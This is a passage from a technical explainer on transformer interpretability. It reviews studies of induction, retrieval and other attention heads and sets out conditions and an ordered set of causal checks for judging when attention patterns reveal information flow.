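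Some of these findings depend on verbal labels for the signals. The share of signals counted as interpretable was 63% in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The 63% doesn't directly apply to the circuits Franco's team discuss in detail, including the "second item in a parallel pair" signal, because they labeled those with a different model, chosen for its stronger interpretations. The examples for that signal are reassuring, though, because many come from computer code, where the signal links the second of two matching variables, such as `ballX` and `ballY`. This suggests the label doesn't just describe names in indirect-object sentences.

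The circuits also come only from sentences that the model completed correctly. GPT-2 small fails for a noticeable share of names, and tracing those failures the same way could show whether the name movers attended to the wrong name, or attended to the right one but were outweighed by other components.

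## When is reading attention enough to trace information flow?

Patching the pattern and values of every head takes many runs, so researchers often use attention to choose a few heads or connections and run causal tests only on those. In most of these studies, removing the chosen set hurts performance more than removing a random set of the same size. This is a fairly weak test, because a random head usually does little on any given task. Attention is less reliable for determining what a single head does or which heads a researcher has overlooked.

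### Induction heads

Induction heads are easy to find with repeated random text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeat a random sequence of 50 tokens once. They add up the attention from each token in the second copy to the token after its match in the first:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Here $r_i$ is a token in the first copy and $r'_i$ is the same token in the second. Averaging over 1,000 sequences and dividing by the total attention gives an induction score between 0 and 1. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. The score doesn't measure what the head copies.

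*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) connected these heads with in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in the prompt to improve later predictions. It measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Removing the induction heads from small models reduced this drop, but removing most other heads seemed to increase it. The paper's explanation is that removing those other heads makes the model worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens for in-context learning to improve.

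Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested much larger models, including Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads. They ranked the heads by a similar score, called prefix matching, and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. The prompts contained labelled examples, such as letter sequences marked "Foo" if they followed a pattern and "Bar" if they were random, and the model had to label a new one. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy (in %) with ten examples, where guessing would give 50%.

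| Task | Full model | Top 1% removed | Only induction attention blocked in the top 1% | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters repeated (Q A Q A) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| One letter, then another repeated (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| Mirrored letters (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 74.6 |
| Word pairs (a fruit and an animal) | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |

The fourth column comes from an edge knockout that stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. On the first task, the knockout lowered performance by 26.0 points and removing the heads lowered it by 31.6, so most of the damage came from losing that attention. On the word pairs, removing 1% of the heads had little effect, but removing 3% lowered performance by 30.0 points, compared with 1.1 for random heads. The knockout accounted for only 17.2 of those 30.0 points, so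 these heads probably do something else as well.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads write a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. To find them, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. This is a causal test, whereas the induction score uses only attention.

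Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two lists did not overlap in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But the function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples by more than removing random heads did. When the top function-vector heads were left in place, this difference almost disappeared in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads in place still clearly lowered accuracy. The effect of removing induction heads therefore probably came mostly from heads that also act as function-vector heads.

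The comparison somewhat favours the function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them using different tasks of the same general type as the test tasks. On the older measure, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. The induction score seems to find heads that matter for one kind of in-context learning but not for the other. Crosbie and Shutova didn't keep function-vector heads intact, but their letter tasks depend more on matching tokens. Their knockout is also separate evidence that the induction attention matters on those tasks.

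A stronger induction score also doesn't mean that a model relies more on its induction heads. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, either on ordinary text alone or with snippets of copied random tokens mixed in. They removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer. In all 12 combinations of model size and training text, this hurt performance on simple few-example tasks more than removing random heads did. At the smallest size, the repeated snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers, yet removing these heads lowered the model's score by only 4.9%, compared with 22.6% for the model trained only on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets produced several redundant copying heads. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, since removing random heads from the ordinary-text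 model raised its score by 17.0%.

### Retrieval heads in long texts

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the researcher hides a sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and asks the model about it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this test to score attention heads. Each time the model writes a token of the answer, a head gets a point if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same as the token being written. The head's retrieval score is its points divided by the number of tokens in the needle.

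About 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and Wu's team called these retrieval heads. Masking the top 50 made every model fail much of the test, while masking random heads had a much smaller effect. When a model with no masked heads invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. In this case, attention in heads already identified as retrieval heads was a useful sign of whether the model had found the needle.

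The retrieval score is stricter than a raw heatmap because it also requires the attended token to match the model's output. But the copy suppression head 10.7 in GPT-2 small could pass this test. Masking 50 heads at once can't distinguish heads like this from heads that supply the answer.

Lists of retrieval heads also vary with the attention score and context length used to find them. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), two attention-based scores for the same heads in an OLMo model had a rank correlation of only 0.54, and the number of retrieval heads varied between 81 and 95. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports that, in models that read both text and images, the lists for different context lengths only partly overlap. But masking the heads found at 8,000 tokens still reduced accuracy at 100,000 to 131,000 tokens to 0.0% for images and 9.1% for text. A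 list of heads chosen from attention can therefore be useful even when the exact list varies.

The harder case is a question whose answer doesn't repeat the words of the needle. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) had already pointed out that a copying criterion could miss heads that retrieve by meaning. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate the problem with a head that reads from "Eiffel Tower" to produce the answer "Yuki". Their score, LOCOS, measures what the head writes. For a head at the answer position $t$ and a source position $j$, it is

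$$\phi_{tj} = A_{tj}\; u_y^\top W_O\, v_j$$

where $u_y$ is the direction that raises the right answer's logit. They add this up over the needle, subtract the length-adjusted total for the rest of the text, and average over many questions. It needs one run per question.

To test the selected heads, Gema's team replaced each head's query, which helps determine where the head attends, with an average that did not depend on the prompt. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on 800 questions. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

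| How they chose the 50 heads | ROUGE-L afterwards |
|---|---|
| No heads changed | 0.401 |
| Retrieval score, from questions with literal answers | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score, from questions with non-literal answers | 0.337 |
| Attention to the needle minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Changing random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402 throughout. The method in the fourth row uses only attention weights but does much better than the retrieval score, which requires an exact copy. So a large part of the improvement came from a better way of reading attention, and the rest from including what the heads write. The ranking also varied between models. With 20 heads in Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only method reduced ROUGE-L further, to 0.118 compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Gema and colleagues conclude that including the output makes the choice of heads more reliable, but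 not always better.

LOCOS and activation patching shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The LOCOS paper advises treating the selected heads as a group that matters collectively, not as a list of heads that each matter alone.

### Tracing connections from a single run

A list of heads doesn't give the route that information took. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace the route backwards without patching:

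1. Start with the residual stream at the last position after the final layer.
2. Write this vector as a sum of what went into it: the earlier stream, the MLP's output, and the vector $A_{ij}f(x_j)$ that each head took from each position.
3. Score each part by how close it is to the sum, and keep the parts above a threshold.
4. Repeat from every position and layer that the kept parts came from.

For a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the importance of part $z_j$ is

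$$\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose $y = (3, 1)$ is the sum of $(4, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The values of $p$ are 2, 1 and 0, so the parts have importance 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The third part gets no importance because it works against the sum, although removing it would change the result.

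Ferrando and Voita's score accounts for the length and direction of each vector, which the norm-based scores from Kobayashi's team do only partly. But it compares each vector with the whole residual stream, not with the model's answer. On indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads from the published circuit, plus several others that appeared in the routes for nearly every sentence. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for sentences with three different names. Their main evidence is this overlap with known circuits, and they don't report how much cutting the routes changes the answer.

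Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search based on patching. They also argue that patching is fragile. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, and earlier researchers traced this with a counterfactual prompt in which the year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found almost the same heads active on both prompts. However, a head can be equally active on both but write different information, a difference that patching would detect and activity counts would miss.

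Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, use a simpler score and check the result by ablation. They run the model once and give every connection the score

$$s = A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert$$

which is the attention weight times the length of the value vector. They ignore connections to the token that marks the beginning of the text, and from a position to itself. Starting at the answer position, they keep the 15 highest-scoring connections, move to the positions these come from, and repeat for four steps in all. They then knock out the kept connections, rescale the remaining attention, and compare the damage with that from ten random sets of the same size. The table gives the average fall in the right token's logit for repeated sequences and in the logit difference for indirect-object sentences, with 100 prompts per row.

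| Task and model | Connections kept | Fall without them | Fall without random ones | Prompts where the kept set did no more damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequence, GPT-2 small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence, GPT-2 medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Repeated sequence, Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
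| Indirect object, Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

Random connections are a weak control because most of them have almost no attention weight, so cutting them changes little. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge this and say that a control with the same total attention would shrink the gap by an unknown amount. The 5.30 fall in logit difference for GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences also looks too large to come from lost information alone. On Wang's sentences, the model's average logit difference was 3.56. If Manvi and Tajreen's sentences are similar, a fall of 5.30 would make the model prefer the wrong name, whereas losing all information about the names would leave it with no preference.

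Manvi and Tajreen found that ranking connections by raw attention worked nearly as well as including the value vectors, though they tested this only for repeated sequences in GPT-2 small. One likely reason for the similar performance is that they had already excluded the beginning-of-text token, where attention weight and vector length usually differ most.

The kept connections almost always included heads 4.11, 5.5 and 5.8, which belong to the previous-token and induction classes, but only sometimes included the later heads of the known circuits. A large ablation effect therefore shows that the method found part of a working route, but not that the route is complete.

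### Letting a classifier choose the heads

Researchers can train a classifier to find heads whose attention differs between two situations, instead of looking for a familiar pattern. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) does this with questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese presenter, a Caucasian American presenter, or either for a talk on Feng Shui when both are equally experienced. The benchmark labels the related identity as the right answer, but Floro and Benedetto treat whether that is desirable as a separate question. They wrote 847 pairs of prompts about 66 cultural items. One prompt in each pair includes the related identity, and the other replaces it with an unrelated one.

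They measured each head's attention from the two identities to the item, then trained a logistic regression to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, with a penalty that favours using few heads. They kept the heads selected by the regression in at least three of five data splits, which left two or three heads per model.

Floro and Benedetto measured how strongly a model favours "either" over choosing a person, and defined binding strength as the difference in this preference between the two prompts in a pair. Blocking the chosen heads' attention from the related identity to the item reduced binding strength by 12.3% to 23.5% in four instruction-tuned models. It fell by 9.0% to 17.4% in the base versions, although the researchers had chosen the heads on the tuned versions. Blocking attention from the unrelated identity slightly raised binding strength in the tuned models. They also tested 100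 random sets of heads from the same layers in each tuned model, and none had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

These controls are good evidence that the chosen attention matters, and they partly address the worry that Floro and Benedetto chose and tested the heads on the same distinction. But at least three quarters of the binding strength remained after the knockout. Floro and Benedetto suggest that they missed heads that attend diffusely but write a strong signal, and that self-repair hides some of the effect. MLP neurons also seem to carry part of the binding.

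Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to whole heatmaps. They trained AP-MAE, an image model that fills in hidden patches of a picture, on the attention patterns of StarCoder2, a family of models that write code, and used it to sort each head's patterns into clusters. A classifier then used only the clusters to predict whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of Java code correctly. It was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. Guessing would give 50%, since half the examples were correct completions.

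They next zeroed the heads that had most influenced the classifier. Removing a small number produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers in 2,000 attempts at predicting the end of a line. The model had originally got half of these attempts wrong, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use if the model is usually right. Performance collapsed when they removed more heads. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this happened on the same task after they removed about 200 to 400 of its 720 heads, depending on which ones they chose. Removing random heads caused a more gradual decline.

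Katzy's team got gains from removing the heads whose patterns were associated with correct answers, and also from removing those associated with mistakes. The patterns helped find heads that matter, but the association didn't predict whether removing a head would help or hurt.

### Hit rates

The table compares how often a set chosen mainly from attention did more damage than a random one.

| Set removed | Result against random sets |
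|---|---|
| Crosbie and Shutova: top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B | more damage in 10 of 10 settings (five two-label tasks, with five or ten examples) |
| Sabry and Belz: top induction heads in each layer | more damage in 12 of 12 combinations |
| Yin and Steinhardt: induction heads, sparing function-vector heads | about the same in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Floro and Benedetto: attention of two or three heads | more damage in 4 of 4 tuned models |
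| Manvi and Tajreen: 59 to 195 connections | more damage in 6 of 6 averages and on 558 of 600 prompts |

The one clear failure is also the only comparison in the table that controls for a competing explanation. The other studies might have had lower hit rates with equally demanding controls. Their successes also apply to sets of heads or connections, which can matter even if several of their members do nothing.

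### Five conditions

These cases suggest when a head's attention pattern is enough to infer what information the head moves. The five conditions below are a rule of thumb, because none of the studies tested them together.

For attention to be enough to trace information flow, the head should put most of its attention on one token that isn't a sink. Wu's retrieval heads attended to the first token when the model invented an answer, so their attention didn't help explain the content of that answer.

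Tracing information flow from attention also requires knowing that the head's OV circuit copies what the head attends to. This is often safe to assume for literal answers, but it fails when a head turns "Eiffel Tower" into "Yuki" or, like head 10.7, suppresses what it attends to.

For attention patterns to be enough, the path from the head to the output should be short. Floro and Benedetto's heads work in the middle layers, at the position of an identity, so later heads have to carry the result to the end of the prompt. The heatmaps of the middle-layer heads don't show what happens to it on the way.

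For attention to show where information comes from, the vector at the attended position should mostly represent its own token, with little mixed in from other positions. Ferrando and Voita found that the first period in a text behaves like the beginning-of-text token through most of Llama 2's layers, even when the period is only part of "St. Thomas", so a head that attends to that period is probably not reading punctuation.

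Finally, the pattern should stay the same when the prompt's wording, length and order change. Testing one prompt isn't enough, since some lists of retrieval heads change with context length.

GPT-2 small's name movers meet these conditions fairly well. Reading attention isn't enough for induction head 5.5, because its heatmap doesn't show that later heads use its output to locate the first "John".

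| Condition | Name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | Induction head 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated attention, not on a sink | Yes, 0.59 on the indirect object on average | Yes, mainly on the token after the first "John" |
| Copying OV circuit | Yes, confirmed from the weights for more than 95% of samples | Probably, since it helps to repeat random sequences |
| Short path to the output | Yes, they have large direct effects | No, it acts through the S-inhibition heads and then the name movers |
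| Little mixing at the attended position | Mostly, though earlier heads mark the name in some sentences | No, previous-token heads have written about "John" there |
| Same pattern on varied prompts | Mostly, but they choose the wrong name more often when both names repeat | Yes, even on random tokens |

Head 5.5 meets the two conditions that are easiest to see on a heatmap, so a researcher who checked only those would confidently reach the wrong conclusion. Heads with weak attention, such as the fuzzy induction head 5.8, can still matter even though they fail the first condition. Even when all five conditions hold, as they nearly do for the name movers, the attention pattern doesn't show that the head is necessary, because backup heads may be able to take over.

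### An order for the checks

A researcher can start with the checks that need the least compute and stop early if the claim is modest. If the claim is only that a head copied a particular token to the output, the first four steps should be enough when their results agree. The compute figures below are for one prompt in GPT-2 small unless stated otherwise.

1. **Vary the prompt and plot the attention.** Change the names, wording, length and order, and set aside heads that attend mainly to sinks. This takes one run for each version of the prompt.
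2. **Test the OV circuit from the weights.** Check whether the head raises or lowers the score of the token it attends to. This takes matrix multiplications but no further runs on text.
3. **Split each head's output by source position.** Measure how much each part adds to the logit difference. The values from step 1 are enough, so this needs no new runs. Doing it for all 144 heads also finds heads that write strongly while attending diffusely, but it only measures direct effects.
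4. **Block the connection.** Do this with and without rescaling the other weights, and compare it with connections that have similar weights but lead elsewhere. This takes two runs, or 22 with ten control connections.
5. **Patch the whole output, the pattern and the values separately.** One counterfactual takes four runs, including the unpatched one, and a second counterfactual takes four more. If the pattern matters, attention-causal communication can help to find which earlier heads produced it.
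6. **Trace the indirect path.** This is necessary when the head has a clear total effect but little direct effect. For head 5.5, path patching takes one run to record what the 72 heads in later layers would receive, and then up to 72 more to test them one at a time.
7. **Search for heads that the heatmaps missed.** Attribution patching takes two forward runs and one backward run, while patching each head in turn takes 145 runs. To find backups, remove heads in groups as well. Testing every pair would take 10,296 runs, so it makes sense to start with pairs that attend to the same tokens.
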